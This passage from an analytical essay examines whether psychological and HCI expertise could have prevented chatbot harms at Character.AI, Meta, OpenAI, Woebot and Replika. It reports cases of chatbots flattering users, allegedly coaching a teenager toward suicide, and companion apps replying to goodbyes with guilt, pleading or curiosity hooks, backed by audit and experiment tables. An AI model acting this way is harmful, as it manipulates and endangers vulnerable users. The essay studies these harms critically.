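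That is a fair point in its defence, and the change was substantial for a product built around such conversations. But the change also shows that the company did not need a scientific breakthrough to restrict minors. There was still no published trial with teenagers, so it acted on incomplete evidence, and it could have done so earlier. The biggest difference was probably pressure from families and regulators.

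The attorneys general complained that the ban applies only to users whom Character.AI correctly identifies as minors, that teenagers can get around it, and that it does not cover a feature called Stories. A buyer of the company could also reverse the ban. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reports that the company expected to find a buyer by late November or early December 2026.

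### Meta's rules for its chatbots

The evidence about Meta consists largely of internal documents. In August 2025 Reuters published passages from *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*, more than 200 pages of rules for the people who built and trained Meta's chatbots. The rules allowed the chatbots to engage a child in "romantic or sensual" conversations. They set some limits, including a ban on describing children under 13 as sexually desirable. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the document, according to Reuters.

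Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed the passages about children after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman Andy Stone called those passages erroneous and inconsistent with the company's policies. The document stated that its examples did not necessarily show the best way for a chatbot to respond.

Several departments had signed off on the document, so the rule is hard to blame on a single careless writer. The reviewers may have noticed the rule and accepted it, or they may have approved 200 pages without reading them closely. Either way, the ethicist approved the document with the rule in it. The document doesn't show how often chatbots had such conversations with children.

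Messages from New Mexico's lawsuit against Meta, made public in January 2026, show that some employees had objected earlier. Reuters reported that in early 2024 Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, opposed letting adults create romantic characters meant to be under 18. Antigone Davis, Meta's global head of safety, agreed. In other messages, about romantic chatbots for minors, employees wrote that they had pushed to let parents turn the chatbots off. They said the leaders of the AI group had refused, saying that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had decided against it.

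The messages about Zuckerberg are other people's accounts of what he wanted. He wanted to block explicit conversations for younger teenagers, according to other notes from the time. Meta accused New Mexico of selecting documents to give a false picture and said the record showed him trying to keep explicit chatbots away from younger users. Meta's response answers the charge that he wanted children to have sexual conversations, but not the complaint that the company overruled staff who asked for parental controls.

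Days before the messages came out, Meta said it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters while it built a new version with parental controls. The verdicts against Meta so far mainly concern its social networks, so they do not establish what the company knew about chatbots.

### Which conditions failed?

People at both Character.AI and Meta received warnings, but these did not change the companies' decisions, so the last of the four conditions for prevention was not met. Character.AI's founders knew the general danger but may never have seen the research on attachment. Google has two rows in the table because it held back its own chatbot and later did business with the founders' company.

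| Decision | Did relevant research exist? | Did it apply? | Did it reach the people who decided? | Did it change the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI opens to teenagers, 2022 | Yes on adults, hardly any on minors | Probably, given how closely the characters resembled Replika | The general warning did, as the LaMDA paper shows; unknown for studies of attachment | No, until 2025 |
| Google considers releasing LaMDA, 2021 | Yes, on humanlike language | Yes | Yes, according to the complaint | Yes, by the same account |
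| Google supplies Character.AI with computing, 2023 | Yes, including the first Replika studies | Probably | Alleged; Google denies any role in the design | No |
| Meta sets rules for romantic chatbots, 2024–25 | Yes on adults, hardly any on minors | Probably | Staff objections did, according to internal messages; unknown for the research | Only in part, until Reuters published the rules |

Google's refusal in 2021 is the only clear example here of caution stopping a release, but similar technology still reached teenagers. Google's engineers left and launched a humanlike chatbot themselves, and Google then sold them the computing power to run it. So even if advice from psychologists had prevented a harm at one company, the harm might have reappeared at another unless a law or an industry rule applied to both. *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison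 Dupré, 2026) reports that Shazeer has since moved again, to OpenAI.

Google now faces a similar claim about its own product. Love (2026), in *Google AI in School Triggered Teen's Mental Health Crisis, Lawsuit Says*, describes a suit by North Carolina parents whose 13-year-old daughter spent months discussing suicidal thoughts with Google's Gemini chatbot. Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot* reports that the parents allege she used Gemini on a school-issued laptop and that it coached her in planning suicide. No court has tested the claims. If the conversations took place after October 2024, Google was already a defendant in Garcia's case and could not plausibly say that nobody had warned it about teenagers and chatbots.

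## What happened when developers did consult psychologists and HCI researchers?

OpenAI began working with HCI researchers in the autumn of 2024, about six months before the April update and almost a year before anyone sued it over a user's death. It later consulted clinicians and set up a council of outside experts. The makers of the chatbots Woebot, Pi and Replika had drawn on psychology or counselling earlier. These cases are the closest thing to a direct test of whether such advice prevents harm, but the test is imperfect because companies that ask for advice probably differ in other ways from companies that don't.

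### OpenAI's study with MIT

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-part project. OpenAI examined how people were already using ChatGPT and ran a randomised trial with the MIT Media Lab.

The first part compared heavy users of ChatGPT's humanlike voice mode with a random sample of voice users. Heavy users were those among the 1,000 people who sent the most voice messages on any one day. In mid-November 2024 a pop-up invited both groups to answer 11 multiple-choice questions, and OpenAI received 4,076 responses. Heavy users were slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend, but only a minority of each group did.

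Because people chose whether to answer, the researchers also looked at behaviour. They wrote 25 classifiers, each of which had a language model answer a question about a conversation, such as whether the user was seeking support or whether the chatbot had called the user "honey". They ran these on more than three million conversations without anyone reading them. Most of about 6,000 heavy users almost never triggered a given classifier, so a company that looked only at its average user would have missed the top tenth, who triggered it regularly, including a few who did so in more than half of their conversations.

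For the trial, the researchers recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 finished. Participants agreed to use a special ChatGPT account for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly gave each person one of three chatbots: text only, a voice with a reserved and professional manner, or a voice with a more engaging personality than usual. They also randomly assigned people to discuss a personal topic each day, such as a treasured memory, a practical one, such as budgeting, or anything they liked. This made nine groups, with about 109 people finishing in each.

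Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and "problematic use" (compulsive or harmful use). The researchers did not measure dependence or problematic use until a week had passed, so they could not see any change during that week.

The researchers had expected a realistic voice to draw out more emotion than text. Among people who had used ChatGPT for the same amount of time, voice users were less lonely and less dependent than text users. With long use, however, people with the reserved voice saw less of others and reported more problematic use than text users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries summarise the result as no difference, which leaves out these findings.

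Comparing people with equal usage also leaves out any harm an engaging voice does by making people talk for longer. Among the heaviest tenth of users, the most common group was the one with the engaging voice and a free choice of topic. This is consistent with such harm but doesn't prove it.

The heaviest users ended the month more dependent on ChatGPT than lighter users and had less contact with other people. But the researchers had randomly assigned voices and topics, not hours of use, so the heaviest users may have differed from the start.

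In *Balancing promise and concern in AI therapy*, Ophir, Tikochinski and colleagues argue that distressed people may simply have turned to the chatbot more often. Participants averaged 5.32 minutes a day and even the heaviest user less than 28, which they consider too little to make people lonely or dependent.

Part of their criticism is mistaken. They object that the researchers predicted people's final scores from their starting scores and usage instead of analysing the change in scores. They imagine a very lonely heavy user who improves a great deal but still ends the month lonelier than most participants. But the method would compare him with people who had started out equally lonely. He would have done better than expected, so his heavy use would count in the chatbot's favour. Phang and colleagues also compared changes in scores across levels of usage and found the same pattern.

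A questionnaire measures loneliness imperfectly, and someone who goes through a break-up in the second week may both talk to ChatGPT more and see fewer people. MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI Study Finds Links Between ChatGPT Use and Loneliness* reports that Cathy Mengying Fang, one of the MIT researchers, was also wary of treating the result as cause and effect.

Participants became less lonely on average, which Ophir and colleagues would rather emphasise. But that finding is no stronger, because every group used ChatGPT and nobody knows how lonely the participants would have been without it.

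Like the larger trial by Kirk and colleagues, this one was too small to detect rare harms. Its practical value was that OpenAI learned to look at the small number of people who talked to the chatbot a great deal.

### Suggesting a break

Based on the study, the researchers proposed that ChatGPT suggest a break to people in very long sessions. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the researchers were unsure how hard to push the product team. Three employees said that some colleagues considered the study too small and not rigorously designed, and the proposal made no progress for months.

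Those colleagues had a point about the evidence, but it was a poor reason to drop the idea. A reminder is easy to add and remove, so it needs much less proof than a ban. OpenAI could also have gathered better evidence by asking heavy users to volunteer, showing reminders to a random half of them, and comparing the two halves a month later. Using volunteers would have respected Phang and colleagues' belief that users should consent before taking part in experiments on their emotional well-being. If the reminders shortened sessions, any difference in well-being would have been evidence about the effect of time spent, which the MIT trial could not provide.

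OpenAI introduced the reminders on 4 August 2025, about four and a half months after the study came out. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) shows a pop-up that reads "is this a good time for a break?" and has two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful", neither of which obviously ends the conversation. The company gave no figures on whether people stopped sooner. Someone who believes the chatbot is revealing the secrets of the universe may well choose to keep chatting.

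The delay probably mattered most to people whose crises developed that spring and summer. If OpenAI had launched the reminders on the day it published the study, Adam Raine would have had them for three weeks.

### The clinicians and the 65–80% claim

By August 2025 OpenAI had worked with more than 90 physicians in over 30 countries, including psychiatrists, paediatricians and general practitioners. The physicians helped write guides for evaluating long, complex conversations. OpenAI had also started asking HCI researchers and clinicians to criticise its evaluation methods. By October, more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors had written ideal answers, rated models' responses or given general advice.

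OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes how the company wrote detailed guides to what the chatbot should and shouldn't do in three areas: severe symptoms such as psychosis or mania, self-harm and suicide, and emotional reliance. The company then used the guides to train and evaluate the model. It estimated that the resulting update, on 3 October, cut undesired responses by 65% to 80%.

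OpenAI produced that figure itself by analyzing real conversations using its own definitions. The company also reported clinicians' ratings and automated test scores.

| Measure | Compared with | Psychosis, mania and similar | Self-harm and suicide | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's estimate from real conversations | August version of GPT-5 | 65% fewer undesired responses | 65% fewer | About 80% fewer |
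| Clinicians' ratings of difficult conversations | GPT-4o | 39% fewer | 52% fewer | 42% fewer |
| Automated tests, share of acceptable answers | August version of GPT-5 | Up from 27% to 92% | Up from 77% to 91% | Up from 50% to 97% |

The clinicians found a smaller improvement than OpenAI did, even though they compared the new model with GPT-4o, which was older and more validating. The two results are compatible because the clinicians judged conversations that OpenAI had chosen for their difficulty. The clinicians' figures are therefore the better guide to how the model handles hard cases. If GPT-4o gave an undesired answer in 50 of 100 such conversations, the new model would still do so in 24 to 31.

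Clinicians agreed with each other on 71% to 77% of the answers. This is moderate agreement, since two people labelling answers "desirable" or "undesirable" by coin toss would agree half the time. It limits what a company can expect from expert advice, because two qualified people will often disagree about what a chatbot should say to someone in distress.

The clinicians also weren't fully independent, because they came from a network that OpenAI had assembled. Some may have rated a model trained on answers that they or their colleagues had written. Language models graded the automated tests, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025).

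OpenAI acknowledged a further problem with the estimate from real conversations. Signs of psychosis or mania appear in about 7 of every 10,000 users in a week, so small changes to a detector can have a large effect on the totals. If a detector found 90% of these people and wrongly flagged only 1% of everyone else, about 94% of its flags would be false alarms.

Even so, the improvement was probably real, and it was fast. The score on the mental health test rose from 27% to 92% in the seven weeks between the two versions of GPT-5. Because OpenAI used the same guides for training and testing, the rise may overstate how much better the model would do on cases the guides didn't anticipate. The update seems to have done little harm to the model's other abilities. On a test of factual questions, for example, accuracy fell from 46% to 44%.

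This is the best evidence that clinical expertise can change how a chatbot behaves. It also makes the earlier delay look worse, because OpenAI had named emotional reliance as a risk in August 2024, and its researchers were running a classifier for signs of dependence that autumn. Yet when OpenAI launched the August 2025 version of GPT-5, it had no emotional reliance test for approving new models. When it later ran the new test on that version, about half of the answers failed.

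None of these measures shows whether users became less ill or less dependent. OpenAI would have needed to follow people over time to find out, as it had done with MIT.

### What outsiders found

The Stanford psychiatrists who tested GPT-5 with Common Sense Media were impressed by both its advice and its ability to detect problems. Nina Vasan told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that it gave recommendations suited to a person's symptoms, where a chatbot might otherwise have given a hotline number. The MIT lab that had worked with OpenAI also found GPT-5 much better in simulated mental health crises. But it still responded poorly when users said they felt addicted to chatbots, which was close to the problem the lab had studied with OpenAI a year earlier.

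Vasan also found that GPT-5 missed harmful patterns in longer conversations, the weakness most relevant to the lawsuits. OpenAI replied in October 2025 that its latest models stayed above 95% reliability on a new set of difficult long conversations about self-harm and suicide. It chose these conversations because models were likely to fail in them, so ordinary ones should go better. But 95% is less reassuring for someone in a prolonged crisis. If each of 20 such conversations had an independent 5% chance of going wrong, the chance of at least one failure would be 64%.

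OpenAI later announced further changes to help ChatGPT notice risk that builds gradually, which suggests it did not consider the problem solved.

In August 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, the default version for users it identifies as 13 to 17. Elgan (2026) reports in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* that this version has tighter limits on subjects such as self-harm and eating disorders, and must not suggest it has personal feelings for the user. Laestadius and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that a company could remove a chatbot's emotional demands. OpenAI adopted a similar idea almost four years later, and only for minors. Elgan sees this as an admission that the company could protect adults too and chooses not to. A more charitable reading is that adults can decide for themselves whether they want a chatbot that talks about its feelings.

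ChatGPT for Teens may not work as designed. *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Common Sense Media tested it and found that promised safeguards were failing. *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports failures in five areas. Common Sense Media campaigns for children's safety and may judge harshly, but it also helped run the 2025 comparison that favoured GPT-5.

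### The expert council and erotic chat

OpenAI announced its permanent council in *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* on 14 October 2025. It had already consulted many of the members informally, for instance on parental controls. The members' fields included mental health, youth development and HCI, so the council was very nearly what critics say should have existed years earlier.

The council could only advise, so its members could not stop a release. OpenAI wrote in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it "remains accountable for the choices we make". This division of responsibility is reasonable, but it left the final decision with the company.

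The first known dispute was about erotic conversations. Sam Altman said in the same month that ChatGPT would soon allow them for adults, before the council had advised OpenAI on how they might affect users' well-being. OpenAI told the *New York Times* that it would ask the council about those effects.

In January 2026 OpenAI briefed the council on its plans for erotic chat, and the members unanimously objected, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. They argued that it could encourage unhealthy emotional dependence and that minors would get around the age checks. One member warned that OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach".

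Child safety advocates had raised the danger to minors in October, as Fortune (2025) reported, so recognizing it did not require a psychologist. The warning about dependence drew more on the council's expertise, and the Replika studies gave it some support.

When the council's objection became public, an OpenAI spokesperson was still describing the upcoming feature, which would produce erotic text but no explicit images, audio or video, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. In late March the company put the feature on hold indefinitely. It told the *Financial Times* that it wanted to research the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026).

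That reason closely matches the council's argument about dependence. But employees had also objected, and investors thought the feature carried too much risk for too little gain. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* reports that the age checks also mistook about 12% of minors for adults. At that rate, about 12 million of the 100 million weekly users under 18 would get through.

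The council probably contributed to the decision, though nothing published shows that its advice alone would have been enough. OpenAI kept working on the product for two months after its own experts unanimously objected. It stopped after the objection became public and other people inside and around the company turned against the plan. Advisers may have the most influence when they supply arguments to people with more power.

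### Woebot, Pi and Replika

Companies that involved psychologists early built different kinds of products. The clearest contrast with ChatGPT is Woebot, a mental health chatbot launched in 2017 by a company whose founder, Alison Darcy, was a research psychologist. It used cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to question the thoughts that make them feel worse, so it had to challenge users. Because staff wrote its replies in advance, it could not learn from users' ratings to flatter them.

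Darcy and two colleagues tested Woebot on 70 young adults for two weeks. Symptoms of depression fell in the Woebot group but not in a group that received an e-book about depression, a difference of about 0.44 standard deviations. Anxiety fell in both groups. The trial was small and short, and the company's founder helped run it. But it measured whether people felt better, which the makers of most companion chatbots never did before launch.

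Scripts also caused failures. In the BBC's 2018 test, Woebot was one of the two apps that did not tell an apparent child victim of abuse to seek emergency help. Having a psychologist in charge did not guarantee that anyone would test the app with obvious messages. Woebot's makers closed the app in June 2025, and Darcy mainly blamed the cost and difficulty of getting approval from the US Food and Drug Administration.

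Inflection AI launched Pi in 2023 as a kind and supportive companion. Mustafa Suleyman, one of Inflection's founders, had helped set up a telephone counselling service for young Muslims as a student. Pi was a modern language model that spoke gently and often asked questions. No trial like Woebot's seems to have tested whether Pi helped or harmed its users, but Inflection reported in March 2024 that the average conversation lasted 33 minutes and that about 60% of people who used Pi in one week returned the next. Microsoft hired Suleyman and most of the staff that month, and Inflection turned to selling AI to other businesses.

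Replika combined the two approaches, adding the Berkeley psychologists' scripts and crisis referrals to an app for friendship and romance. Clinicians had helped build the app that the students credited with preventing a suicide attempt and that the Reddit users felt trapped by. In February 2023, Luka removed erotic role play, then restored it for existing users a few weeks later after many protested. Italy's data protection authority fined the company €5 million in 2025.

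| Product | Psychological expertise | Main design choice | Benefit or harm measured | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woebot | Founder was a psychologist | Scripted therapy that questions the user's thoughts | Less depression after two weeks in one small trial | App closed in 2025 |
| Pi | Founder had counselling experience | Open-ended, supportive conversation | Engagement figures; apparently no comparable trial | Most staff left for Microsoft in 2024 |
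| Replika | Clinical psychologists wrote scripts | Companionship and romance, with crisis referrals | Some users reported benefits, others dependence | Still operating after an Italian fine |

Comparing three products cannot isolate the effect of expertise, especially since Woebot also used different technology. But it does suggest that a product's purpose matters more than whether a psychologist worked on it. Woebot's psychologists decided what the product was for, while Replika's wrote one part of a companion that other people had designed.

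### When expertise deepens attachment

Psychological knowledge can also make a chatbot harder to leave. Therapists learn to be warm, remember what people tell them and make it easy to confide, and those skills are just as useful to a company that wants users to come back. Bickmore and Picard warned of this in 2005, after their trial with Laura.

Later products support this. In 2021 Darcy and colleagues surveyed 36,070 Woebot users, who within days rated their bond with it about as highly as patients in other studies had rated theirs with human therapists. The researchers welcomed this because a strong bond usually goes with better results in therapy. For a companion chatbot that delivers no treatment, the same score could be a warning sign. OpenAI's model behaviour team had spent years turning a cautious chatbot into what Hill and Valentino-DeVries called "a warm, empathetic friend". The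 team later warned about the April update.

Developers should still consult psychologists, because a chatbot trained on approval can learn to encourage attachment without a psychologist's help, and somebody has to recognise when that is happening. But an expert who is asked only to make a product more engaging may do more harm than no expert. It is therefore useful to ask a company what it told its advisers to improve and whether they could object to that goal.

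### Which advice came in time?

Woebot's psychologists shaped the product before anyone used it. OpenAI often had the relevant advice, or the warning behind it, long before it acted.

| Advice or warning | When it was available | When OpenAI acted | Situation by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study whether users become emotionally attached | Spring 2024, when testers said they would miss the voice | Autumn 2024 | No lawsuit against OpenAI over a death |
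| Suggest breaks in long sessions | Around March 2025 | August 2025 | Reports of users in crisis; the Raine family sued later that month |
| Test models for emotional reliance before release | August 2024, when OpenAI named the risk | October 2025 | After the Raine suit |
| Stop the chatbot claiming feelings for users | December 2022, in the Replika research | August 2026, for teenagers only | After many lawsuits |
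| Do not launch erotic chat | January 2026 | March 2026 | After many lawsuits, but before release |

OpenAI was quickest to accept advice that committed it only to more research. It usually acted on advice to change the product only after publicity or a lawsuit. That order doesn't prove that the pressure caused each change, since OpenAI was already working with physicians before the Raine family sued, and good tests take time to write. But the speed of the October improvement suggests that technical difficulty explains only a small part of the delay.

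Erotic chat is the one known case in which OpenAI's outside experts objected to a product before release and the company then held it back. By then OpenAI was defending several lawsuits over users' deaths, which must have made a warning about suicide and dependence much harder to ignore. A similar council in 2023 would have advised a company that had never been sued over a death and whose chatbot was the fastest-growing consumer product in history.

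## How much did commercial incentives decide?

Some critics say the companies understood the danger and went ahead because flattery and attachment made money. A chatbot maker earns more when people keep coming back, and people in experiments say they would return to a chatbot that takes their side. On this view, if OpenAI had hired a psychologist in 2022, it would have been better informed but would have released much the same product.

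If the critics are right, we would expect companies to back away from a safer product when it loses them users, and to make their products safer once harm costs them money.

### When the safer model was less popular

OpenAI did not always judge ChatGPT by how much people used it. Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that in early 2023 the company hired an audience measurement firm to count users by the hour, day, week and month. Some colleagues asked why usage mattered, because the company had until then prized impressive research demonstrations.

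By August 2025, usage mattered a great deal. When GPT-5 replaced the more validating GPT-4o that month, users protested. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes whose author said GPT-4o had helped with anxiety and depression and "felt... human". Complaints about GPT-5's tone and performance filled Sam Altman's question session on Reddit, according to *‘We Hear You’: OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025).

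On 8 August, the day after the launch, Altman announced that subscribers to the $20-a-month Plus plan could keep GPT-4o. He wrote that OpenAI would "watch usage" while deciding how long to offer older models (quoted in Willison, 2025). Within days GPT-4o was back in the standard menu for every paying customer, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal (VentureBeat, *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*).

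OpenAI took about a day to agree to bring back the more validating model, and more than four months to add a reminder to take breaks. The comparison is a little unfair because restoring an existing model is easy, but it still suggests that the company responded faster to complaints about losing the model than to complaints about overuse.

But a company that cared only about attachment would not have withdrawn GPT-4o. Restoring it could also be defended as humane, because the Replika research had shown that sudden changes distress people who depend on a companion. OpenAI (2026) gave a more practical reason, which was that some subscribers had asked for more time to move work such as "creative ideation" to newer models and preferred GPT-4o's style.

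The company had promised "plenty of notice" but gave users 15 days, announcing the final retirement on 29 January 2026 and carrying it out on 13 February. Users revolted again, partly because they found the newer model cold (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). OpenAI said it was retiring GPT-4o because only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). That figure understates the model's popularity, because it is a share of all users and only paying customers could choose GPT-4o. By then several lawsuits concerned the model, and officials had privately worried about containing its harms. Low usage and legal risk were both reasons to retire the model, and nobody outside the company can tell which counted for more.

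The most direct evidence of commercial pressure is a message Turley sent to all employees in October 2025. He declared a "Code Orange" and wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen", according to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. He said the new, safer version of ChatGPT was not connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% by year-end. That same month, Altman announced that the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and that ChatGPT could again behave more like a friend.

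Turley's message is strong evidence that managers saw a tension between safety and growth. But it came six months after the sycophantic update, so it is weak evidence of what they wanted in April. The growth target also didn't specify how to reach it, and faster answers or better search might have added 5%. In October, OpenAI also released the update that clinicians rated as a clear improvement for users in distress. The company was pursuing both aims, and it is unclear from the message which it would have chosen if they had directly conflicted.

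### What companion apps do when users say goodbye

The makers of companion apps depend even more on attachment. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, a Harvard Business School working paper, looked at how these apps respond when a user tries to leave. (The first author, Julian De Freitas, is not Daniel De Freitas, the co-founder of Character.AI.)

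The researchers first checked whether people say goodbye to a chatbot at all, since users can just close the app. People had done so in 23% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an older chatbot, and in about 12% of conversations in two newer collections. Goodbyes were more likely in longer conversations. An app can therefore often detect when an engaged user is about to leave.

The researchers then audited six popular apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with the companion, and sent a prepared goodbye. The researchers repeated this 200 times per app, and two of them sorted the replies by hand. They counted a reply as manipulative if, for example, it made the user feel guilty, hinted at something the user would miss by leaving, or ignored the goodbye.

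| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average for the first five apps was 37.4%. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation (a company with a legal commitment to a social purpose), was the only one of the six that sold no premium extras. That fits the incentive argument. The gap between PolyBuzz and Chai fits it less well, because both carried advertisements and sold extras, yet PolyBuzz's characters were more than four times as likely to pressure the user. Companies that make money in similar ways evidently still have a lot of choice in how their apps behave.

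An audit of replies cannot establish that anyone planned them. People say "You're leaving already?" to each other, so a model trained on human conversation may say it without being told to, especially while playing a clingy character that another user invented. But the companies' responsibility does not depend entirely on intent, because anyone at these firms could have typed goodbye 200 times, as the researchers did, and read the replies.

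In the main experiment, 1,161 American adults talked for 15 minutes to a companion called Jessie, which ran on GPT-4. They then said goodbye, and Jessie gave either a neutral reply or one of five manipulative ones, chosen at random. After that they could leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes. In a later experiment, another 1,137 people read one of these exchanges, set in an imaginary app, and rated on a 100-point scale whether they would stop using the app and whether its maker deserved to be sued.

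| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Would stop using the app | Maker deserves to be sued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.23 | 16 | 46 | 17 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 | 43 | 17 |
| "No, you're not going", with a grab at the arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 | 37 |
| "I didn't even get an answer!" | 1.46 | 55 | 60 | 20 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 | 16 |
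| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 0.93 | 42 | 70 | 31 |

The promise of "one more thing" drew almost 16 times as many messages as the neutral reply, though the paper's summary gives the largest effect as 14 times. It worked as well after a five-minute conversation as after a 15-minute one, so it did not need an established bond. Curiosity explained much of this promise's effect, and anger explained part of the effect of the other replies. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed.

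De Freitas and colleagues also read 250 conversations in which people kept writing after a manipulative reply. Three quarters of them repeated that they wanted to leave, and 43% answered politely. One told the chatbot, "You have been more than enough". Nass and his colleagues had already found that people tend to be polite to computers.

The last two columns are the most relevant to incentives. Begging and physical threats made people want to quit the app and punish its maker, so a company has a commercial reason to remove them. The curiosity hook kept people longest and provoked no detectable backlash. If the ratings predict what real customers do, competition will discourage crude manipulation but not subtle manipulation.

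That condition may well not hold, because the participants were new to the app and were paid to take part. The hook held their attention for less than an extra minute and a half, and nobody measured whether they came back the next day. The experiments show that a chatbot can delay a user's departure, but not that doing so earns a company money.

### What Meta did with its own research

Critics wish OpenAI had employed people to study how its product affected users. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had employed such people for years.

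In 2021, Frances Haugen, a former Meta employee, leaked internal company slides to the *Wall Street Journal*. According to the slides, 32% of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse. Lawyers for American school districts later described a 2020 study called Project Mercury, by Meta's scientists and the survey firm Nielsen, in a court filing summarised in Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025). In that study, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, and compared themselves with others less.

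According to the filing, Meta stopped the study and did not publish the result. The company said internally that bad press about Facebook had tainted the findings. One employee insisted that the study showed a causal effect, and another compared staying silent to tobacco firms withholding what they knew about cigarettes. Meta's spokesman Andy Stone said the company ended the study because its method was flawed.

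Meta's objection has some merit. People who give up Facebook know they have done so, and if the news has told them that it makes people miserable, they may expect to feel better and report that they do. But a company that wanted the answer could have run a better study. The filing is also one side's selection from non-public documents, and Project Mercury studied Facebook users, not teenagers in particular. NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) reports that Arturo Béjar, a former Meta employee, testified in August 2026 that internal studies had found much higher rates of harmful experiences among younger users than Meta admitted publicly.

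Courts began ordering social media companies to pay for harm to young users in March 2026. On 24 March, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for endangering children. The next day, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a young woman who said she had become hooked on their services as a child. The Los Angeles jurors found, by ten votes to two, that both companies knew their designs were dangerous and had failed to warn users, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Verdicts against Meta, YouTube reshape legal protections for Big Tech* (2026). Both companies said they would appeal.

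In August a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay another $567 million, mostly to treat young people. That brought the state's total to $942 million, or about six days of profit for Meta, which made roughly $60 billion in 2025. Education Week's *Court Orders Social Media Giant Meta to Pay $567M* (2026) notes that Meta's shares fell by less than half a percent.

Later that month, in the middle of a federal trial, Meta settled with most of the states while denying their allegations. The maximum payment was $17.1 billion, according to News From The States' *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B* (2026). Meta put the total at about $18 billion, of which $5.3 billion depended on TikTok and YouTube accepting similar terms, according to *Meta agrees to pay up to $18B* (de Andres and Alacaci, 2026). The remaining $12.7 billion, spread over ten years, would cost Meta about 2% of its 2025 profit each year.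 Nora Freeman Engstrom, a law professor at Stanford, told NPR that the sum was "hardly a body blow".

The product changes may matter more to Meta than the money. It agreed to a default limit of two hours a day for users under 18, a block between midnight and 6 a.m. that only a parent can lift, and an independent auditor who may speak directly to the attorneys general.

Meta's history is evidence against the idea that expertise is enough. The company had the researchers and their findings, yet it accepted many of these limits only when it was on trial. But Meta is not a random sample of what companies do with research, because lawsuits expose studies that managers ignored, and nobody has a reason to sue over a study that improved a product. Stone maintains that Meta listened to parents and made real changes for more than a decade.

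### Flattery that nobody planned to profit from

Sycophancy is harder to blame on the profit motive, since researchers found it in assistants from companies with different business models. Anthropic sold largely to businesses, Meta gave its Llama models away, and OpenAI sold subscriptions to the public. In the simulation by Williams and colleagues, a chatbot became manipulative even though nobody profited from it.

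In December 2025, 42 attorneys general wrote to AI companies about "sycophantic and delusional" outputs. ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses* lists Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and Replika among the recipients. This range suggests that the attorneys general did not blame sycophancy on one business model, though a letter of complaint does not measure the problem.

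The April update also complicates the view that flattery is always profitable. It won its A/B test, but its release became what Hill and Valentino-DeVries call "an embarrassing reputational stumble". A well-informed company interested only in money might have held the update back, in which case better research would have served its commercial interests too.

Commercial motives could still have had a less direct effect. A company that competes for users has an obvious reason to train on what users like. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to fall back on the March version for its gains in maths and coding, though keeping those gains is different from choosing flattery.

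Commercial incentives are therefore a poor explanation for why chatbots began to flatter people, but a rather better one for why companies were slow to stop it. Public embarrassment put an end to the flattery that everyone noticed, but the milder flattery of the March version remained. Similarly, the curiosity hook did not provoke the anger that the cruder tactics did.

### How knowledge and cost combine

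Critics tend to blame either ignorance or greed, but a simple calculation shows how the two can depend on each other. Suppose a feature will earn a company $10 million. The company thinks there is a 1% chance that the feature will cause serious harm, which would cost the company $100 million in damages and lost business. A company that cares only about money will launch the feature if

earnings > probability of harm × cost of harm to the company

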